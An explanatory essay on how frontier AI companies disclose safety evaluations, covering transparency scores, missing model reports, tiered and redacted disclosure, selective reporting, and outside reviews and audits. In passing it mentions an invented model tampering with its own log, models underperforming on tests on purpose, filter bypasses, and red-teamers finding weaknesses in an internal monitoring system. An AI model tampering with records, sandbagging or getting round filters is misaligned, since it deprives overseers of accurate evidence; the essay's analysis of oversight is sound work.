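Full marks would have raised Google DeepMind's overall rating only from 20% to just under 21%, so the separate score is a better measure of disclosure than the total.

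Companies can also disclose more or less than they promise. On another criterion, telling the public about risks, xAI scored 75% and Google DeepMind 25%. Yet Google DeepMind, despite its lower score, published a detailed report on how it applied its framework to Gemini 3 Pro, while xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, even though it had promised to share evaluation results.

Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The researchers publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can at least check whether they scored G42 generously.

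### What current reports cover

It is more useful to compare disclosures by which stages of a model's life they cover and which outsiders took part than by page count, which is a poor guide. The developer of Model A, the invented model from earlier, could write 200 pages about its tests on days 100 to 135 without mentioning the tampering on day 60 or the existence of Model B. Five pages on those two subjects would be more useful to most readers.

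The table combines the safety index's findings, which rest on evidence up to 3 June 2026, with the later reports described in earlier sections.

| Company | Tests before release | Internal use and unreleased models | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Strong on automated AI research and misaligned behaviour | Describes staff use in system cards; covers some unreleased models in periodic risk reports | METR and others; no independent audit of its evaluations |
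| **OpenAI** | Covers the broadest range of risks | Publishes accounts of some incidents; discloses how outside tests relate to internal use | A diverse group, all offered compensation |
| **Google DeepMind** | Similar to the other two leaders, with less detail in model cards | Includes internal use in its framework | Some, with compensation offered; no formal audit |
| **Meta** | More than before, but nothing on manipulation | Has not disclosed how outside tests relate to internal use | More than before |
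| **xAI** | No results on automated AI research; weak elicitation | Has not disclosed how outside tests relate to internal use | Did not answer the institute's survey questions about them |

Anthropic covers the most stages, while OpenAI tests for a wider range of risks and works with a greater variety of outsiders. Readers concerned about a model sabotaging AI research would learn more from Anthropic's approach, while those concerned about criminals using a released model might prefer OpenAI's.

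None of the three leaders had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed, so readers had no direct evidence of how much those models would help a person do harm. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its evaluations.

Companies also disclosed little about risks during internal deployment. Only OpenAI explained how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said the tests were "only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use begins. That is good advice, but other companies may well test just as late, and they avoided the criticism by not saying. A scoring system that relies on voluntary answers needs to penalize silence at least as heavily as an unflattering answer, or companies will learn to leave the question blank.

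### Late and missing reports

In spring 2025, two of the leading companies broke with the custom of publishing a report on release day. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published its model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google explained that the first version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

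Both explanations have some merit. An experimental model may change before its full launch, and a company need not write a long report on every minor product. But the company decides for itself what counts as experimental or frontier, and the public could use both models in the meantime. Google's reason would not be valid under California's law today, because making a frontier model available to the public counts as deployment even if the company calls the model experimental. OpenAI's reason might be valid if its model fell below the law's computing threshold.

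The case of Grok 4 is worse. When xAI released the model in July 2025, Dan Hendrycks, one of its safety advisers, said that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card until August. That month it also issued the final version of its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that this version dropped the specific capability thresholds in an earlier draft, and that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but outsiders could not judge it because the company did not clearly justify it.

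The largest count of missing results concerns China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study, gives figures that break down as follows:

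| Public disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some other safety disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

Even when these developers published a result, they usually did so after people could already use the model.

The count reflects only what companies have published. They may have tested many of the 813 models privately and shown the results to the Chinese government. According to the Future of Life Institute, China requires security assessments before some AI services launch, but no binding national rule explicitly addresses the catastrophic risks that frontier developers test for. Chinese officials could therefore know much that the public does not, though perhaps not about bioweapons or loss of control.

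SemiAnalysis also counted every release equally. The 857 models came from nine companies in under six years, so they were almost certainly not all frontier models, and a small translation model does not need the same report as a company's best system. The count also starts well before it was customary anywhere to publish safety results. Without a similar count for American companies, which also release many minor models, the 3.6% doesn't show how far behind the Chinese developers are. A count of only each company's most capable model in each year would be more informative. The disclosure rate would probably still be low, since the institute's reviewers found little or nothing to assess when they graded risk assessment at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

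### Do the scores cover unreleased models?

A developer that said nothing about Model B would lose few points, if any, under the three systems. The transparency index assesses one released model per company. None of the framework rating's 65 criteria is specifically about internal deployment, although some could apply to it. For example, Anthropic got full marks for promising to repeat its evaluations at fixed intervals and as the computing power used in training grows. A company could keep that promise for a model it never releases.

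The safety index covers internal deployment the most. One of its indicators covers the controls companies use to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour during internal use, and its survey includes three questions about internal deployment. But its risk assessment indicators apply to each company's current flagship model, and a company that doesn't want to discuss its unreleased models can ignore the survey.

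Scorers could improve on this without access to any secrets by asking each company whether its staff use a model more capable than any it has released, when that use began, and whether it has published test results for the model. A refusal to answer would count as a zero. Anthropic would have done well on these questions in August 2026, when it disclosed Model 2, and would have earned credit that existing scoring systems largely don't give for such a disclosure.

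### Has scoring changed what companies do?

The effect is clearest in the transparency index itself. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, IBM and two smaller companies wrote reports for its 2025 edition that they would otherwise have had no reason to write. The index's researchers had to prepare the reports for the other six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

The evidence that scores change companies' wider behaviour is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy in full, as OpenAI had done. A year later, the institute recorded that Anthropic had published one. The recommendation may have helped, but California also passed a law with whistleblower protections during that year. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's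 president, believes the survey is already affecting companies' internal discussions, but he would like that to be true and outsiders cannot observe those discussions. Mistral, which came last in the index, has objected to its method.

xAI's record suggests that any effect can wear off. It shared more about its risk assessments for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the winter edition, than it had for the one before. In 2026 it did not answer the survey for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

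Companies have also weakened their promises despite low scores. Two revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were rating the frameworks, and both lost marks. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed details of how it would monitor models after release and stopped naming the internal councils responsible for decisions. The safety index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if risks became too high.

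Stelling and colleagues argue that public ratings encourage improvement because companies care about their reputation with regulators and potential employees. This is plausible, but the research they cite for it is mostly about corporate reputation in general, and one of the four works is a survey of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents, presumably cited by mistake. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company might write impressive commitments to get a better score and then not follow them.

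The ratings show that companies have room to improve. A framework that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies cannot easily argue that such commitments are impractical. Researchers could test whether the ratings cause improvement by comparing practices that a rating covers with similar ones it leaves out, before and after the rating is published. If companies improved only on the covered practices, the rating would probably be the reason.

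## What may be kept from the public, and who should see it?

A developer that scores poorly on openness may still have good reasons to withhold some information. Criminals could use a published method of getting past a model's filters, and a developer that publishes every question in a test may have to discard the test. Other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, mainly protect the company. Few of these reasons justify hiding a whole evaluation from everyone. Under tiered disclosure, a developer gives different amounts of detail to the public, trusted outsiders and government, so it can withhold a dangerous paragraph and still publish the result.

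### Details that could help an attacker

Suppose that staff testing the hypothetical Model A find a prompt that gets it to answer virology questions its filters should block. If the developer publishes that prompt in its model report, anyone can try it immediately. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), test methods can also be sensitive if they draw more dangerous capabilities out of a system rather than just testing for them.

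Security specialists have argued about such secrecy for over a century. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder. But hiding a design doesn't remove its flaws, and a company that relies on secrecy gets less help from outsiders who might find those flaws before an attacker does.

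The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The developer of Model A would fix its filter and then report that testers had found a way around it. Sometimes the public can safely be told about a weakness in general terms even before it is fixed. For example, METR's *Updates* gives attackers almost no useful information when it reports that one tester from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026 and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

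Delaying disclosure works less well for biology. If an evaluation turns up an easier way to grow a dangerous virus, that information stays dangerous even after the developer repairs its filter. A delay is therefore suitable for most software flaws, but some facts about weapons should probably never be public.

### Test questions

Published questions can end up in the data that developers use to train later models. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions in Model A's virology test leak, and that the next model memorises those answers but still gets only 62% of the other questions right. Its score will be

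20 + 0.62 × 80 = 69.6%,

up from 62% with no gain in ability. With a danger threshold of 70%, that is nearly a false alarm. A developer could also train its model to refuse or fail the leaked questions, and then the score would hide a real danger.

This is a good reason to keep most of the questions private, but one or two are enough to show readers what kind of knowledge a test measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends that reports on benchmarks include one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025 met the STREAM standard's requirement for a sample question. A trusted evaluator could check the rest of the questions, and the developer could publish the harmless ones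 when it retires the test.

### Commercial and legal reasons

A full account of how testers got the best performance out of Model A might reveal **trade secrets**, such as software tools that a competitor could copy. Usually the developer can publish the result and roughly how much work it took without revealing the method. This is harder when the secret details are themselves the evidence. For example, to judge how far AI is speeding up a company's research, an outsider may need to know which research methods have improved, which is what a competitor would most like to know. In such cases a reviewer has to see the evidence in private and state what it supports.

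Release plans are easier to deal with because they need to stay secret only until launch day. Before then, a developer can refer to the model by a neutral name, as Anthropic did with "Model 2".

**Competitive pressure** is partly a worry that a company that discloses problems will look worse than one that doesn't. When Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, most of the press coverage led on its higher estimate of the risk from misalignment, while The Next Web thought the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters was more serious. A competitor with the same gap and no report would have had no bad headlines. The best remedy is to require every developer to report. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53 in a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), saying the law would create "a level playing field".

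The other worry is that news of one company's progress will make its competitors speed up. Charnock and colleagues would let developers keep some figures confidential for this reason. But this worry is a weak reason to withhold safety methods, which competitors ought to copy. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read each other's system cards and risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but often find too little detail to be very useful. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share such information privately, so it spreads mainly through publication.

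Legal exposure may explain why companies in the 2025 transparency index scored lower on disclosing their models' risks (32%) than on disclosing their capabilities. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a product, while disclosing its risks could make lawsuits more likely.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what would protect a developer, evaluator or government body from legal or reputational consequences if it disclosed a risk before anyone had a remedy. Participants suggested safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report. Without them, people may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. A sensible safe harbour might stop a court from treating the report itself as an admission of fault, but leave the company liable if it did nothing about the danger.

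### Would companies stop looking for risks?

A company that has to publish bad news may prefer not to discover any. Suppose a company cares only about its own costs. It will run a voluntary test if

*p* × (*G* − *L*) > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the test reveals a danger, *G* is what the company gains by finding it early, *L* is what it loses by disclosing it and *C* is the cost of the test.

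Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of a bad result, which would be worth $20 million to the company to know about. If the company can keep the result to itself, the test is worth 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million, so the company runs it. If publishing a bad result would cost the company $15 million, the test is worth only 0.1 × $5 million = $0.5 million, so the company skips it. If reporting a bad result confidentially to a regulator would cost $5 million, the test is worth 0.1 × $15 million = $1.5 million, so the company runs it. The figures are invented, but they show why confidentiality could lead to more testing.

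Another possible solution is to penalize companies for not testing. In this example, the company loses $0.5 million by testing and publishing, so any larger penalty for skipping the test would change its decision. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. That would be enough here if the company had promised the test in its framework and the state was likely to notice that it was missing. The objection is still a good one for tests that developers haven't promised in their frameworks.

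### Three tiers for biology evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum published its tiers in March 2025 and describes them as its member companies' preliminary thinking. The approach is precautionary, so information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will neither help anyone do harm nor draw attention to a way of doing it.

- **Public.** Everyone can see the research question, the field of biology, the general method, the expertise of any human participants, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. If the benchmark itself is public, the developer should report its methods and results in full.
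- **Trusted networks.** These may include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. They also get the complete threat scenario, detailed methods, a detailed interpretation of the results and an account of how testers improved the model's performance.
- **Private recipients.** Only those responsible for controlling the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency, see specific weaknesses in a model, details of its training data and private test sets. Evaluators may see the test sets too. The developer can share a weakness more widely after repairing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

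The companies and their advisers did not agree on whether developers should describe elicitation publicly. Many experts wanted them to, in line with the STREAM standard. The Forum therefore put elicitation in the second tier, but suggests that a developer might publish the number of hours its testers spent or the general principles they used. Most reports could easily include the hours, which would at least let readers distinguish a serious attempt from a brief one.

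Four of the public items, including the main findings and the models tested, can move to a more restricted tier if the results are alarming. Some experts think a developer should be especially open when it claims a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level.

Publishing less detail when a model succeeds at a dangerous task makes some sense, because a detailed account of success is closer to a set of instructions than an account of failure. But it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models, and it lets the developer choose the disclosure tier after seeing the score. Readers would also learn to treat a report with little detail as a sign of danger, which would reveal much of what the developer meant to hide. Developers could avoid some of these problems by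 assigning each item to a tier before the test and explaining any later change.

The guidance is also inconsistent about whether to name publicly available models. In one passage, the Forum recommends naming such a model even if this increases the hazard, because outside security experts can then help. In another, it advises against naming any model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The first rule seems better once the developer has had time to fix the weakness, since customers can't take precautions if they don't know which model is affected.

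### One evaluation, sorted

On day 120, the developer of Model A tested a version without safeguards and found that it crossed a danger threshold. The table sorts the details of that evaluation, which are invented, into the three tiers.

| Part of the evaluation | Public | Trusted networks | Private recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 74% without safeguards, 62% with them; threshold 70% | Scores for each type of laboratory task | – |
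| Human comparison | 15 virologists averaged 55% | – | – |
| Questions | One of the 100, without the name of the virus | – | The other 99 |
| Threat | A small group uses the model to fix failed experiments | The virus, and the steps at which the model helps most | – |
| Elicitation | 200 hours of work, with web search | The prompts and software | – |
| Way round the filter | After the repair: that it existed, and for how long | – | The exact wording |
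| Training data | Whether the developer excluded virology papers | – | The texts that most improved the model's biology |

Under the Forum's guidance, the developer could replace the whole first row with "high risk", but publishing the scores would be better. The scores might attract a criminal's attention, but they contain no instructions. They also show customers and officials that Model A stays below the threshold only while its safeguards work.

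Jackson and colleagues report support among workshop participants for a similar division in risk models, which estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a given harm. Participants wanted general findings shared widely, and detailed scenarios and numerical inputs reserved for trusted technical bodies. Some also wanted the amount of detail each recipient gets to depend on its security clearance or legal powers. For example, a health agency might need to know about a virus but not the wording that gets past a filter.

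### California's redaction rule

In California, developers decide what to redact from the documents they publish under SB 53, but section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code allows only redactions necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits is not a permitted reason. A developer could presumably redact its release plans only if they qualified as a trade secret.

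In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. In Model A's report, a suitable notice might read: "We removed one paragraph for cybersecurity reasons. It describes a filter bypass that we have not yet fixed." Readers would then know that a weakness existed and could ask later whether the developer had fixed it.

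The rule lets the developer decide which redactions are necessary and does not require it to show the original to anyone, so the copy it must keep for five years is useful only if an investigator later asks for it. The developer also does not have to restore the paragraph after repairing the filter.

A larger problem is that the law requires only summaries. A developer has to justify blacking out a paragraph but not leaving it out from the start, so this duty could encourage shorter reports. The ban on misleading statements only partly limits this.

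An outside reader can offer better assurance. At the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A developer could ask for a similar statement from a reviewer who had read its unredacted model report.

### The case for public evidence

METR called for openness about unreleased models in January 2025 but accepted that companies need not share everything. That June, it published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, a note on the information that would let outsiders see those risks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a more ambitious argument in September 2026.

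Cotra argues that companies will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But people can't agree on standards until they have a common understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. Companies' current claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and reports only an overall verdict, outsiders have to rely on its judgement about questions science has not settled.

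Evaluators should therefore publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust them not to lie, but could decide for themselves what the evidence meant. Cotra expects this to bring in scientists who would lose from a catastrophe and would gain much less than company employees from moving fast. It would also help people tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that limited staff time and companies' intellectual property make complete openness impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

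In an earlier post, *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra describes how confidentiality hindered METR's work on the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to explain in advance how each fact it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk. It could ask about specific concerns, but not make an open-ended request such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. For months, only a few METR staff could discuss all the evidence. When they could talk to more of their peers, they discovered considerations they had missed.

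*AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes the most disclosure. It favours immediately making almost all experiments, training runs and algorithmic secrets public, mainly so that governments and companies would make better decisions. Cotra likes the idea but concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditing.

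More modestly, Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that the public see a report compiling the evidence about a company's current and near-future risk, rather than the company's argument that its models are safe. This fits Cotra's aim well, since a company making a case for safety has a reason to leave out whatever weakens it.

Cotra is writing about loss of control, where the evidence is mostly about how models behave. A record of Model A's best virology advice might help a terrorist, but a record of the model tampering with its own log would not. Cotra's argument is therefore compatible with strict access tiers for biology, but much harder to reconcile with secrecy about tampering.

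### The case for confidential reporting

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that the people who can act on a danger should see the details, and that few others need to. According to the framework text that Stelling and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind may give governments information about a dangerous model, including the design of the evaluation, the results, any tests of robustness and plans for reducing the risk, all subject to confidentiality. An official with that information could prepare hospitals or warn gene-synthesis companies without alerting criminals.

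Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in favour of more openness, argues that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials must hear about it immediately. A public report takes longer because someone has to remove the dangerous parts first.

Confidential reviewers can also see more than the public. Because METR had the full text of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it could comment on the redactions planned for the public version. Brundage (2026), arguing for rigorous audits of AI companies, points out that outsiders examine AI systems less strictly than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Investors likewise rely on auditors who have seen company records that they haven't, but those auditors can apply long-established standards, which AI safety lacks.

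The industry groups that opposed parts of SB 53 wanted less reporting, partly because they feared that information could be stolen from the state office. Trusted reviewers are also targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Secrets could leak from each additional recipient, which is a reason to send the most dangerous details to very few people but a weak reason to withhold a test score.

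Developers can report both to the public and to independent auditors. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### Facts and trust

Researchers could settle some of these disagreements with evidence. They could test whether a detail helps attackers by giving one group of novices a report that includes it and another group a report without it, then comparing how well the groups do on a harmless stand-in task. If companies opened their records, researchers could also check whether a duty to publish discourages testing by comparing how many tests companies ran before and after the duty began. Whether outsiders would make good use of more evidence is also a factual question. Hall and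 colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open software is safer only if people study the code for flaws and developers promptly fix them.

Other disagreements are about whom to trust, and experiments on novices will not resolve them. Cotra asks the public to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement. Under confidential reporting, the public has to trust both, and trust officials to act on what they read. People who mainly fear criminals or a foreign government will want few recipients, while those who mainly fear that a company or their own government will abuse a powerful model will want many, because secrecy would stop anyone else from using the information to challenge those institutions.

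If developers had to publish each redacted passage once the reason for secrecy had passed, or after the 12 months that the Forum suggests for weaknesses, readers could check whether the original justification was honest. They would have reason to trust a company more if its redactions had covered real weaknesses, and less if they had covered merely embarrassing test results. Passages about weapons would have to stay secret, so a reviewer with access to the originals would have to check those.

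## How can outsiders tell whether a disclosure is complete?

A redaction shows readers that something is missing from a model report. But if a developer leaves out a whole risk evaluation, readers can't tell from the report, because they have no list of the evaluations the developer ran.

A developer can report selectively without lying, and sometimes without meaning to. Staff may discard a run because the software crashed, rewrite a test that seemed too easy, or never write up an experiment because the team moved on. These decisions may each be reasonable, but staff often make them after seeing the score.

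### Choosing among five tests

Suppose that Model A really can help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer has five versions of a test for this ability, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one misses the ability is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

A developer that chooses which version to report can therefore usually find a reassuring result. If it had to publish all five, the results would all be reassuring only if every version missed the ability, and the chance of that is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

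The next table shows what readers should conclude if they start out thinking the model has a 50% chance of having the ability, and if the test never finds an ability that isn't there. For example, if the developer ran five versions of the test and published the most reassuring result, the chance that the model has the ability is still 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 1), or about 45%.

| Versions run | Chance that at least one misses the ability | Chance of danger after one reassuring result, chosen by the developer | Chance of danger after all results, if all are reassuring |
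|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 51% | 34% | 8% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 49% | Less than 0.001% |

A developer could publish the same page whether it had run one version of an evaluation or ten. The result is useful evidence if it ran only one and almost worthless if it ran ten, but readers don't know how many it ran.

Real tests are less independent than this. A model that underperforms on purpose may do so on all five versions. The developer then gains less by choosing among them, and readers learn less from seeing them all.

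California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can check whether the model report includes the tests promised in the framework. A reader could discover this way that a promised virology test was missing, but could not discover four unreported versions of a test that the developer did report, or an experiment that the framework never mentioned, such as the checkpoint test on day 60.

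### Searching the company's records

A reviewer with access to internal records could look for unreported results directly, though Anthropic had trouble doing this even with its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) for cybersecurity evaluations that accidentally had internet access. On 30 July, the company disclosed the three hacking incidents mentioned earlier.

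Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search so that it could disclose quickly, and the agents missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material to share with METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

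The July disclosure was incomplete even though Anthropic was apparently trying to find everything. METR's involvement helped before its staff had read the missing transcripts, because someone at Anthropic had to collect the files. This is a good argument for outside review, even when the reviewers have little time.

But no outside team could read such records itself. At one minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Reviewers have to rely on AI to search, and in this case Anthropic used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. A search also finds only what someone thought to look for, so a scan for internet addresses would not find an unreported virology test.

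### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. It supported this with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

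Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. METR (2026) had more information when it assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 earlier, in March. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

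Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

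The reason for the verdict matters as much as the verdict itself, because one model's limited capabilities offer no reassurance about the next, stronger model. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not learn that reason.

The review also shows that redactions can change readers' conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a legitimate security reason to withhold the examples, but people who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring, and they could not have known this until METR told them.

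Jurkovic and colleagues could compare Anthropic's internal and published versions, but they could not detect an experiment that both versions omitted. The report is also limited in scope. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the report, explains that Anthropic covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, which are not the only catastrophic risks.

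Anthropic disclosed some embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz discusses several, including AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training in which grading could influence the models' written reasoning. A company determined to hide bad news would probably have hidden these first, so disclosing them is some evidence of candour. Mowshowitz finds them reassuring only if Anthropic did not silently leave out something worse, and nobody outside the company can rule that out.

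METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. Anthropic shared the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

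Anthropic could redact this review too, but METR could describe any redactions important to its conclusions. In its companion study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other reviewers should include a similar table. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but they know roughly what it is about and can ask for it later.

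### Can a reviewer be independent of the company?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because of its personal ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

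The other objection, which seems more serious, is that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Even a reviewer with no friends at the company can't establish that a disclosure is complete if the company decides which files to hand over and can end the arrangement. A bank supervisor can legally demand records, but Amodei's promise gives METR no such power. METR's reviews still have value, since its October criticisms were plainly not what a captive reviewer would write. But they depend on Anthropic continuing to give METR access, much as METR's earlier pilot study depended on four companies that could have withdrawn without public notice.

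### Audits of the whole organisation

An audit can be harder for a company to avoid, depending on who requires it. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, as described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Six companies have also promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes what they agreed to on 29 September, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines they accepted in December.

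| | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs an auditor** | Every large frontier developer | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, voluntarily |
| **When** | Yearly from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies, if later | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| **What the auditor assesses** | Compliance with the Act, and the internal controls meant to ensure it | Whether the company's safety controls work |
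| **Who gets the findings** | The state emergency agency, the Attorney General and, in redacted form, the public | A committee of the company's board |
| **Penalty for not having one** | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | None |

Neither arrangement includes a direct check of whether the company has disclosed all its risk evaluations. The Illinois audit comes closer, because an auditor assessing compliance should check that a model report contains all the summaries the Act requires. The auditor must explain each deviation from the Act and recommend improvements.

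If the developer of Model A left its day-120 test out of the report, an Illinois auditor could find the omission by comparing the report with internal records. But if neither the framework nor the Act required the developer to report the day-60 test, the auditor could know about the tampering and still conclude that the developer had complied.

The five versions of the virology test are a harder case. The developer might argue that it made one assessment and that the other four versions were drafts. Unless the auditor rejects that argument, the selective report will pass. An auditor could find the drafts by borrowing a method from accountants, who compare a company's list of payments with its bank statements. Every test run uses computing power, so the auditor could compare the list of reported evaluations with the computing logs and ask about any runs missing from the list.

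The Illinois auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor must also be independent, but the developer chooses and hires it. Levi and colleagues mention no limit on an auditor's other business with the developer. A firm that also sells the developer safety tests or consulting would have a reason to be lenient, so the published report should at least list the firm's other contracts with the developer.

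California has taken a step towards common rules. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom has signed one bill on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and another that creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CIO Dive does not describe either bill as requiring frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit, which Illinois's Act does require.

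The White House accord starts a year earlier than the Illinois audits but would give the public much less information. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure staff fix any problems. The published commitments do not require companies to release the auditor's findings, or even a summary. If an auditor discovered that a company had left an alarming evaluation out of its model report, the company could deal with it privately.

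The timetable is also odd. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company "will aim" to have the board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor would have one month to produce anything for that review. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

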